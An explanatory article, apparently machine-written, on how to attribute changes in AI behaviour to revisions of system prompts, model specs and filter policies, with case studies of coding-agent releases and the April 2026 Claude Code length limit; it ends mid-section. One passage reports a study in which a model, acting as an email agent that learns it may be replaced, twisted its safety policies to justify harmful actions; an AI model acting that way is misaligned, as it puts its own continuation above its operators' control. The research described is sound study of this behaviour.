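# Attributing changes in AI behaviour to specific revisions of written specifications

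## Written specifications, their revisions and what a causal claim requires

Attributing a change in an AI system's behaviour to a revision of its written specification means deciding whether the new wording caused the change, and how much of it. A specification here is a text in ordinary language that people write to govern how an AI system behaves, or how a filter or reviewer judges its outputs. A revision is one identifiable change to that text, from a single line to a full rewrite. Attribution is difficult because behaviour also changes for other reasons. A company may edit its chatbot's instructions and release a new model on the same day, and users may begin asking for different things that week.

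Identifying the cause correctly matters mostly because the right fix depends on it. If one sentence in the instructions made a coding assistant careless, an engineer can fix the problem within minutes by deleting that sentence. If the carelessness came from training, deleting the sentence won't help, and the company may believe for weeks that it has fixed the problem.

### System prompts, model specs and guard policies

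Chatbots and coding agents run on large language models, which generate text in response to text. Before the user's first message, the application sends the model standing instructions called the system prompt. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) place the system prompt at the top of an instruction hierarchy. If it forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, the model should refuse. Applications usually also send extra messages and descriptions of the tools that the model can call. Everything sent to the model except the user's prompt makes up the instruction stack.

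A new system prompt takes effect with the next response, because the model processes the prompt each time and doesn't need retraining. Neumann and colleagues point out that developers can therefore change policy quickly, as when Anthropic's prompts for its Claude models went within months from permitting some sexual or violent themes in fiction to prohibiting graphic ones. They also observe that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their system prompts do, and that users may attribute a prompt's effects to the model itself.

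A model spec is a developer's document stating how its models should behave, for use in training and evaluation. OpenAI has published one since 2024. Anthropic calls its equivalent a "constitution", and *Constitutional adapters* (2026) counts 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the 2026 revision. Publishing a revision does not by itself change a model. The text affects behaviour when people build training data and tests from it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation" and names humans, not the model, as its primary audience.

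*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, gives a detailed example of how this can work. The researchers trained a model on a constitution in three stages. They first used synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings. They then had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answer questions with the constitution in view, kept the answers that were consistent with it, and trained on those answers with the constitution removed from the input. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a judge model set the reward by checking each answer against the constitution. An edit to one sentence of the constitution could therefore alter the documents, the sample answers or the judge's verdicts. In the second stage, the constitution serves first as a prompt and then affects training through the answers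 it helped produce.

The publication date of a model spec is a poor guide to when behaviour should change, partly because training takes time. OpenAI aims its Model Spec at roughly zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It also says the text and behaviour can differ because training can teach unintended behaviour and cannot cover every situation, and because a model may generalise from its examples in unplanned ways. When the company reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026, it said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

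A model's behaviour can also cause a revision to the spec. OpenAI calls its spec descriptive in many ways, says that much of the writing summarises work already under way, and lists patterns in its models' behaviour among the things that prompt an update. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the spec, the company may correct either one. An outsider who finds that a model matches a new edition therefore cannot tell from that alone which was changed to fit the other.

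Guard policies are the written rules that a safety filter or a human reviewer applies to a model's inputs and outputs. Revising one can change what users see even if the model itself is unchanged. How soon that happens depends on how the filter works. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a filter that takes the policy as input along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies, so a new policy takes effect from the next item. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and, in the company's words, "never actually sees the safety policy", so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) are also trained, using synthetic examples that a model generates from a written constitution.

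One test can include both designs. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared its own filter, which receives no policy at run time, with six open models that received a 14-category policy along with the content. The six models would receive any edit to that policy immediately, but the Iris filter would not change until its makers retrained it. A filter that receives a revised policy may still not follow it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image filters on pictures that call for different decisions under different rules, and found that existing models often recognised risky content without reliably following the changed policy. Human reviewers also respond with a delay, because they must read a new rule and learn to apply it.

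### Recording which version produced which response

Comparing old and new wording requires knowing which wording was in force. The usual tools for tracking this come from software engineering. A dated snapshot is a complete copy of the text as it stood on one day. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, for example, links to a copy with the date in its address. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Changing even a comma gives a different string, so two people can check that they have the same version by comparing hashes instead of reading the whole text. A change log lists what changed, when, and ideally why. A rollback restores an earlier version, but it is also a new revision with its own date and possible effects.

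All of these identify a text, but tying a response to a text takes a separate record, made when the response is generated. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide useful terms for this in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*. A prompt version is the content of a prompt at one point in time, a run is a single execution of the prompt, and the run configuration is whatever else the developer sets when calling the model, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Many prompts also contain placeholders that software fills in at run time, for example with a customer's details. The hash of such a template can stay the same while the text that reaches the model changes, so a careful log includes the filled-in text, or a hash of it, together with the identity of the model and its tools.

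Developers often lack such a log. Liang and colleagues interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 at work, surveyed 50, and examined 72 tools. One interviewee worried about running the wrong prompt: "Am I using what we agreed upon?" Another developer, who was building an agent to play a video game, lost track of which model an earlier run had used and had to search GitHub to find out. Among survey respondents who rated the question, 83% said help finding out which prompt version a run used would be very or extremely useful, and tools for that exist. The figure was 86% for help finding out which part of a change might explain a difference in behaviour between two versions, which none of the 72 tools offered.

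Developers may use different editions of a model spec at different stages of training and evaluation. One edition may have guided the people or models that wrote the training examples, another the judge that assigned rewards, and a third the final evaluation. The claim that a model was "trained on the October spec" could therefore be true of only one of these stages.

### Defining the effect

Suppose an engineer has both versions of a text and wants to know what the revision did. Let *x* be an input, such as a stored conversation that ends with a user's request. Let *Y*(new, *x*) be the score that a grader, meaning a model or person who labels responses, gives to the response under the new text: 1 for a refusal, perhaps, and 0 for an answer. *Y*(old, *x*) is the score under the old text. The causal effect of the revision is then

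effect = average over *x* of [ *Y*(new, *x*) − *Y*(old, *x*) ]

with the same model weights (the numbers that training sets), the same inputs, the same tools and the same grader on both sides. If a model refuses 62 of 1,000 requests under the old text and 80 under the new, the effect is a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the refusal rate. The average is a net figure. It would come out the same if the new text caused 40 fresh refusals and removed 22 old ones, and it holds for that mix of requests only. A line about medical advice might have a large effect on questions about medicines and none on questions about spreadsheets.

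Statisticians call the two scores potential outcomes, because each would occur under one of the two conditions and only one condition actually occurs. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery she would have lived only one more year, but nobody can observe that. This inability to observe both outcomes is the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name the literature associates with Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Likewise, when a user receives a live chatbot reply under the new text, nobody can observe the reply the old text would have produced, or what the user would have typed back.

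A language model is much easier to test than Joyce, because an engineer can freeze its weights and send it the same input again under the other text. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) formalises this by treating each prompt as fixing a probability distribution over outputs. It considers how a prompt changes the probability of an event, such as a response on a given topic or in a given style, instead of tracking individual words. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) applied the idea to user prompts. The researchers classed each prompt as polite or not, wrote a counterpart of the opposite kind, sent both to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time, and compared the lengths of the replies.

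Re-runs recover only a model's average behaviour. Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, so the same text can yield a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, and a single pair of responses proves very little. A re-run also cannot show how the rest of the conversation would have gone, or restore a web page that has since changed. It needs the old weights, which outsiders do not have once a company withdraws a model.

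A revision changes a text's length, word order and tokens as well as its meaning, so a change in behaviour that follows it may not be a response to the new meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 919 medical exam vignettes. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was swapped and 14.1% of the time when a sentence was paraphrased with its meaning kept, a difference within statistical noise. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first rate would have suggested sensitivity to gender. They also revisited an earlier study of medical prompts that had reported effects of patient demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests reached significance against a paraphrase baseline. The method did detect a clear gender bias in a task of guessing occupations from biographies.

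These were edits to user prompts, so the 14% figure should not be applied to system prompts, but the logic applies well enough. An engineer who deletes a sentence and sees refusals fall has measured the effect of deleting that string, which may be all anyone needs to decide whether to leave the sentence out. Claiming that the rule the sentence expressed had been causing the refusals goes further, and requires some idea of how a harmless rewording would have affected them.

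### The words, the training and the launch

People who say that a new text "changed the model" may mean quite different things. The definition above covers the effect of changing the text given to a model while its weights stay fixed. It suits system prompts and filters that receive their policy at run time.

The effect that a revision's wording has through training is the difference between a model trained with the old text and one trained with the new, with all other training held equal. In an unusually clean example, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by a taste for affordable things and the other by a fondness for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about each spec, and then trained both copies on the same chats expressing preferences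 such as cream cheese over Brie. The model trained on the affordability spec went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on the American culture spec endorsed more pro-American positions in politics.

Their later experiment looks more like an ordinary revision. Li and colleagues took a spec of five rules and made two longer versions of matched length, one explaining the reasons behind the rules and the other adding detailed sub-rules. They trained models on each version and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. With the bare rules, one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations. Matching the length matters because the gain could otherwise come from having more text. *Constitutional adapters*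 takes a similar precaution by building a second training corpus from an invented handbook on careful work, which mirrors the structure and tone of Anthropic's constitution but contains no ethics.

Training also introduces chance, because two runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their training runs with four random seeds. A company that trains one large model on a new spec sees only one of the possible results.

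The total effect of a launch that included the new text compares the whole product before and after, counting changes to weights, prompt, tools and filters together. This is the relevant number for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it doesn't isolate what any one text contributed. Suppose reviewers object to 10% of responses from an old model with an old prompt, and to 4% after a launch that replaces both. The total effect is a drop of six percentage points. Suppose also that they object to 9% of responses from the old model with the new prompt, and to 7% from the new model with the old prompt. The new prompt then reduced objections by one point on the old model and by three on the new one. Both figures are correct, so how much of the improvement came from the prompt depends on which model is held fixed.

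### What else may have changed

Outside a controlled comparison, something that the definition holds fixed usually changes. A confound is anything else that changed along with the revision and could explain the shift. The most obvious kind is bundled changes, which a company releases together, so their effects cannot be separated by date. Traffic drift is change over time in who uses a system and what they ask of it. Adversary adaptation occurs when attackers among the users change their methods in response to the revision. Reviewer sampling bias arises when the items that reviewers see do not represent all the items. A yardstick change is a change in the rule or the grader that moves the measured rate while behaviour stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges a small effect of this kind in its chart of compliance over time, which scores older models against more recent policies. Carryover is an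 effect of an earlier version that persists after the company has replaced the text.

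## Release histories of coding agents: what changed and what was recorded

Coding agents are programs that let a language model read files, edit code and run commands on a developer's computer. Their makers release new versions often and leave most old ones available for download. OpenCode, an open-source agent, had 930 stable releases between June 2025 and August 2026, or about two a day. An outsider can therefore install last year's version and see what it sends to the model, which nobody can do with an old version of a chatbot on a website.

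In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) examined stable releases of OpenCode, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They tried to capture a request to the model from each of the 1,911 releases published before 25 August 2026, and succeeded for 1,886.

### Capturing the instruction stack

For each release, the researchers started a fresh container, an isolated software environment with an empty working folder. They installed that exact version and redirected its requests to a server on their own machine instead of the model provider. The user's message was always "I AM THE USER PROMPT", so they could find the user's words in the request and treat the remaining text as the agent's. Some agents first ask a smaller model to write a title for the session. The server answered those requests with a fixed title, then saved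 the first request to the main model with a hash. The researchers ignored later requests because those depend on the model's replies, so two versions could differ there for reasons unrelated to their instructions.

The raw requests contain the date, so comparing them directly would have shown a change almost every day. To avoid this, Paixão and colleagues replaced five values with placeholders: the date, a temporary folder, the installation folder, the operating system's kernel version, and the version number that Claude Code puts in its requests. They then split the text into sentences and compared each release with the one before it.

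Of 1,867 such transitions, 544 (29%) changed a sentence or a tool definition. In the other 71%, new wording in the first request cannot explain a change in behaviour, at least under the default settings used in the study. Among transitions that changed anything, the median change was between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. But for each agent, 5 to 10 transitions accounted for half of all the characters edited. Some releases also named a different model in the request, so any new wording arrived with a new model.

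The net change in length understates how much of the text changed. Across the five agents, developers added 306,176 characters in whole sentences and removed 263,685, a net gain of 42,491. Small edits can also matter a lot to researchers studying the output. Claude Code's instruction about comments in code changed five times, from a ban on comments unless the user asked for them to advice to match the existing density of comments. A researcher who counted comments in AI-written code over that period could easily have attributed the difference to the model. A length limit in Claude Code's instructions raised a similar problem in April 2026, when it overlapped with other changes.

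Much of the text in a coding agent's requests is outside the system prompt. In the latest Claude Code release that Paixão and colleagues captured, the system prompt took up 9,517 of 74,078 characters, or 13%, while the definitions of 20 tools took up 77%. The description of one tool, Workflow, ran to 19,290 characters, more than all the instructions outside the tool definitions. It includes a behavioural rule that limits the tool to cases where the user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. Tool definitions made up 72% of Qwen Code's latest request and 63% of OpenCode's, but only 41% of Codex's and 19% of Gemini CLI's. Comparing only system prompts would miss most of the text that Claude Code's makers can revise.

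### A large change reversed within a day

Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool, ToolSearch, which lets the model look up other tools when it needs them. The captured request shrank from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later; *Claude Code v2.1.70 Released* (2026) dates that version to 6 March 2026.

This seems very useful for attribution because most of the text disappears and returns within a day, too quickly for users' habits to change much. If some behaviour had changed on the first day and changed back on the second, the tool definitions would be an obvious possible cause.

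The definitions may not have returned for everyone, however. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.70 fixed errors for people who connect through a third-party gateway, a server that sits between Claude Code and the model. It detects such a connection and turns off part of the tool-search feature. Paixão and colleagues had connected every release to their own local server, which Claude Code may well have detected as a gateway. If so, the full definitions returned in their capture but not for developers connected directly to Anthropic. Two later entries fit this reading. Version 2.1.71 removed a stray message that appeared after every ToolSearch call, and 2.1.72 let people behind a gateway turn tool search back on with a setting. But both entries could concern only tools that users had added themselves, so a capture of the same two releases over a direct connection is still needed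 to settle the question.

Version 2.1.70 also fixed a bug that caused empty replies right after a ToolSearch call. The company traced the bug to how its server formatted tool descriptions. If a developer saw fewer empty replies on 6 March, the cause could have been that fix, the restored definitions, or both.

Anthropic's servers can also alter a request after it leaves the user's machine. Claude Code puts a short block containing its version number at the start of the system prompt. Anthropic tells gateway operators that its own servers strip this block before processing the prompt, while any other provider receives it as part of the text. It also warns them that the fields and defaults Claude Code sends depend on how the developer connects. A captured request is good evidence of what one set-up sent, but the model may have received something different, and another user's copy may have sent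 something different.

### Reasons in the development record

Paixão and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind the changes, but only for the four open-source agents, because Claude Code's development history is private. Even with a public history, the responsible edit was hard to find, because a programmer can replace a model's instructions by changing one line of code to point to a different prompt file, without editing either file. The researchers had an AI agent explore the code and identify the commits (recorded code changes) behind each difference. Human reviewers checked a sample of 798 links between differences and commits and found 795 correct.

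The commits formed 496 units, of which 440 were pull requests, meaning proposed changes that come with a description and often a discussion. Developers gave some reason in 90% of the units. They explained the change to the text itself in only 236 units (48%), and in another 42% they explained only the accompanying code, such as a new feature. Commits outside any pull request gave no reason in 38% of cases, against 7% for pull requests. Tafreshipour and colleagues, cited by Paixão and colleagues, had earlier found that only 21.9% of commits that changed a prompt mentioned doing so.

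When developers did explain the text, they usually said they wanted the model to behave differently. They gave this reason in 146 of the 236 units, including a Gemini CLI fix meant to stop the agent from making changes when the user had only asked a question. They mentioned safety in only 13 units. They rarely mentioned it even when they rewrote the rules on permissions and operations that are hard to reverse, citing it in two of the 24 such units with a stated reason.

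A stated reason helps with attribution because an investigator can use it to predict what should change, and in which direction, before looking at the data. For example, the investigator can test whether Gemini CLI now leaves files unchanged when asked a question. Without a stated reason, the investigator has to check many behaviours, some of which will have changed by chance.

The reason given for an edit is evidence only of what the developer intended. If a burst of complaints prompted the edit, complaints may fall afterwards whether or not the new wording works, because bad weeks tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

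### Published prompts and transmitted prompts

Reading an agent's source code is easier than capturing its requests, but it can give the wrong text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, reports that Codex takes its working prompts from a file that it refreshes from a server. The templates of earlier versions remain in the public code, but the program no longer uses them, so dating an edit to one of them reveals nothing about what the model received. Because the file is refreshed, a prompt can also change without a new release, and an old release installed today may not send what it sent when it was new.

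Gemini CLI is also difficult to analyse because its code assembles the prompt from sections that settings switch on or off. For *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) wrote a program that switched every section on. This produced a 245-line prompt containing everything the agent might send, though a given user may receive less. Mason also found that Claude Code 2.1.50 contained instructions to always use its to-do list tool and to never use it while preparing a commit. The effect of deleting either instruction would depend on whether the other was still there.

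When a company doesn't publish a product's code, outsiders rely on leaks and on whatever the company releases. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merges four community collections into a set of 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Only 31 are official, all copied from Anthropic's release notes. People extracted the other 376 from running products or reconstructed them. The set has both an official and a leaked prompt for five Claude models, and the leaked prompts are five to eight times as long.

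| Claude model | Official prompt (words) | Leaked prompt (words) | Share of official text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

The last column gives the percentage of five-word sequences in the official prompt that also occur in the leaked file. The high figures suggest that four of the leaks contain mostly genuine versions of the published text. The remaining 17,000 or so words in a typical leak can't be checked this way, because no official text exists for them. The Sonnet 4.6 leak might come from another date or product, or somebody may have altered it.

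The official and leaked prompts also differ in content. On average, safety policy made up 34.5% of the official prompts and 8.9% of the leaked ones, while material on tools made up 17.1% of the official prompts and 57.2% of the leaked ones. These percentages are too rough for the decimals to mean much, because the researchers used a program that puts each paragraph into a single category by its keywords. In a check on 48 paragraphs, it chose the right category 35 times. For tools and for safety, it was right in four cases out of six. That error rate is unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as 17% against 57%.

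The leaks are particularly poor for dating changes. Between consecutive official prompts for Anthropic's Sonnet models, an average of 1,319 words were added or removed. In a chain of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period, the average was 15,049. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the official text grew by 859 words and the leaked text by 6,987. Some of the extra change in the leaked text could be real revisions to unpublished instructions, but it could also appear because one person extracted the tool descriptions and another did not. Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat the leaked chain as evidence of how unstable the leaks are, not as a history of what Anthropic deployed.

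An official archive can date a change in the published part of a prompt to the interval between two editions, such as when a rule about violent fiction became stricter. It does not show changes to the tool descriptions or anything else the company leaves out, so an unchanged archive is weak evidence that the instructions stayed the same. xAI's public repository of Grok prompts also covers only what the company puts there. A dated edition of OpenAI's Model Spec records a text that may never appear in a model's input. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the texts, and they leave open whether the differences between prompts change what a deployed model does.

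### Thirty-five releases with one model

Running old versions on real tasks makes release histories much more informative. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, leaving out one that a bug had crippled. They ran the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server for every release. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in all. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and a task counted as resolved only if the agent's fix passed the project's tests.

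This design removes several of the usual confounds. The model's weights, the tasks and the tests stayed the same throughout, so the results can't be due to a new model, drift in traffic or a change in how performance was measured.

The share of bug-fixing tasks resolved showed no significant trend across releases. It averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the best results came from v0.0.14, near the start. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

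Differences in the resolve rate between neighbouring releases are hard to interpret because two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, two identical releases tested in this way would differ by up to about seven percentage points in 19 of 20 comparisons. The biggest single-step gain that Ben Sghaier and colleagues report, from 27% to 34% between v0.5.0 and v0.5.1, is about that size. With 34 steps in the history, one or two such jumps would probably occur even if nothing had changed. The full range of 16 points is wider than chance would normally produce, so some of the releases probably did differ.

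Experiments with other agents support this caution. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the effect of switching harnesses, meaning the software, prompts and tools around a model, with the effect of rerunning the same harness unchanged. On 45 difficult tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% in both cases. When run with the Claude Opus 5 model, a year-old release of Claude Code solved as many of the 45 tasks as the current release, to within one task.

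The token counts give a clearer signal. Alibaba released Qwen Code v0.1.5 one day after v0.1.4. Both versions resolved 26% of the tasks, but tokens per task rose 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool calls rose from 7.28 to 10.59. (The paper's discussion gives 139% for the same step, which doesn't match its per-task figures, and the paper also reports two different resolve rates for v0.5.0.) The new release merged six pull requests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to two of them, one that rewrote the agent's code search tools and one that restructured how tool output reaches the model.

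That explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the code changes. The researchers did not rerun v0.1.5 with one pull request undone, so the experiment shows that the release raised token use but not which part of the release was responsible. Rewriting a search tool can revise the specification by changing the description that the model reads when deciding whether to call the tool. It can also change how the tool works and how much text it returns, which are not part of the specification.

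The longer-term rise in token use has the same ambiguity. From the earliest releases to the latest, the first message to the model, which includes the system prompt and tool definitions, grew by about 8%, and the number of exchanges with the model rose by 18%. Together, these changes would increase the tokens used for that message by about 27%. Total token use rose by some 70%, so most of the increase must come from the accumulated conversation, which the agent sends again at every step. New wording could have made the model take more steps, but so could a tool that returns less useful results.

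The model's weights were fixed, but the researchers used each release's default sampling settings, which control how the model picks its words, and v0.5.1 changed those defaults. Results for one model may also not apply to another. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two rival harnesses with one model, but 14 points above one of those rivals with another.

Paixão and colleagues propose isolating the effect of the text by varying the captured instruction stacks while holding the model, the tasks and the execution conditions fixed. This is straightforward for a change to a general rule, such as the one about comments, but harder when text and code changed together. If v0.1.5 altered the arguments its search tools accept, a model working from the v0.1.4 descriptions would make calls that fail, and the comparison would measure the effect of that mismatch instead of the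 effect of the wording.

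## Claude Code, April 2026: a length limit among overlapping changes

In March and April 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Only one revised a specification, by adding an instruction to the system prompt that limited how much the model wrote. The others were a lower default setting and a programming error, so the system prompt explains only part of the decline.

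### Three changes on different schedules

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had produced slightly less capable work with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users said the product felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to find. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

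Anthropic introduced the programming error on 26 March, in a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn too. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

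Anthropic then added the length limit on 16 April, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Under the new line, the model had to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

| Change | In force | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March to 7 April | People using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
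| Bug that discarded past reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | People using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who resumed idle sessions |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | People using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

On these dates, the length limit did not overlap with either of the other changes. It was live from a Thursday to the following Monday, so it cannot explain any complaint made before that Thursday.

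The release notes suggest that the return to high effort reached subscribers at different times. On 7 April Anthropic listed it for Team and Enterprise subscribers and for people who pay by API key or connect through certain cloud providers. That entry omits Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, whose default is given as "now high (was medium)" in Anthropic's notes for the week of 20 April. The earlier change to medium effort had reached at least some Max subscribers, since the 4 March release note in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* names Max and Team users of Opus 4.6. If the notes are complete, a Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 had both medium effort and the length limit for four days, while a Team subscriber had only the length limit. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got a new model and the length limit at once. The notes for that day's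 main release list dozens of changes but not the length limit, so users could not have learned about it there.

Users' habits also determined what they noticed. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left idle on his own machine, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A developer like him would have run into the reasoning bug constantly, while one who opened a new session for each task would never have seen it. An average over all users understates the effect of such a bug on the sessions where it occurs. If a bug lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points in one session out of ten, the overall rate falls by only two points. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback.

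Anthropic's staff could not easily reproduce the reasoning bug either, because two unrelated experiments confounded their tests and hid it. One was a test of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause.

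Outsiders could see that Claude Code's behaviour had changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each produce this pattern. More sessions of the same kind would have measured the decline more precisely, but they would not have shown which of the two caused it.

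### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic identified the length limit by line ablation, a method xAI had also used on Grok's prompt in July 2025. An engineer runs a set of tests with the full prompt, deletes one line, runs the same tests again and compares the scores. If nothing else changes, the difference in scores estimates the effect of that line in that prompt.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks before the release and found no regressions. During the investigation, it ran more ablations on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in its next release.

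Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which can matter by itself. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested this on coding agents that received records of past sessions, some of them full of stray instructions. Each agent had four attempts at a task. Deleting the lines flagged as instructions raised the number of successful attempts by 0.60 on average, but deleting the same number of other lines raised it by 0.48, so most of the gain seems to have come from shortening the text. Prompt length is unlikely to explain the Claude Code result, because the limit took up only two sentences in a very long prompt. But those sentences set two limits, one of 25 words and one of 100, and Anthropic does not report testing them separately, so either one may have done all the damage.

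InfoQ also cites much weaker evidence from a Reddit user, who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the limit. The user wrote a script to counteract five unwanted behaviours in the model and said it improved the output, which InfoQ took as confirmation that the length limit had lowered quality. But the script changed five things at once, and the phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", does not occur in the limit Anthropic published. Capturing the requests from the releases before and after 20 April, as Paixão and colleagues did for their study, would show which instructions remained.

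### Whether chance could explain the 3% drop

Anthropic did not publish the number of evaluations, the number of tasks or a margin of error. Suppose the broader set had 20 independent evaluations and the length limit affected none of them. At the usual 5% significance level, each evaluation would have a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Half of all false alarms would be apparent improvements, so the chance of at least one apparent drop would be about 40%.

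However, the agreement between two models is strong evidence against a false drop. If the noise in their scores were independent, a given evaluation would show a false drop on both models 0.06% of the time (2.5% of 2.5%). Across 20 evaluations, the chance of at least one such coincidence would be about 1.2%. The real figure is probably higher, because the two models are closely related and attempted the same tasks. It also depends on how many lines the engineers tried removing. With 20 lines and 20 evaluations for each, the chance of at least one coincidence rises to 22%.

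Anthropic also had a reason to expect the length limit to do harm, since it believes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. It therefore seems more likely than not that the limit did some harm. The size of the effect is less certain, because choosing the one evaluation with a visible drop tends to exaggerate it. Repeating that evaluation on new tasks would have been a fairer test, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

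The weeks of clean results before the release are weak evidence against an effect, because an evaluation can easily miss a drop of three points. Suppose the model completes 70% of tasks without the line and 67% with it. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level, and gives each version of the prompt its own random sample of tasks. The number of tasks needed per version is

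n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33] / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because neither version can get an easier sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models this way and found that the variance of the difference in score on a task was typically about p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Here that is 0.21, about half of the 0.43 in square brackets above, which reduces the requirement to about 1,830 tasks. Two versions of one prompt should agree more often than two different models do. In the Qwen Code experiment, reruns of an unchanged release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, and at that rate the engineer would need about 1,065 tasks.

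Repeating each task also helps, because averaging removes some of the randomness in the model's answers. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging together reduce the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against lowering the model's temperature to reduce randomness, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between tasks, which repetition does not remove.

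An engineer who ran each of 500 tasks once under both prompts would detect a true three-point drop only about 31% of the time, assuming Wang's typical variance, so several evaluations of that size could easily all miss it. The same doubt applies to a much bigger revision that Anthropic described in July. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, so readers cannot tell how large a loss those evaluations could have missed. Liu and Han, for example, found that a year-old release did about as well as the current one, but the older release had solved 34 of 45 tasks, with a 95% interval from 61% to 86%.

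### When two lines interact

Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Combinations are hard to analyse with line ablation, as an invented example with two lines, A and B, shows.

| Lines in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| A only | 69% |
| B only | 69% |
| Both | 65% |

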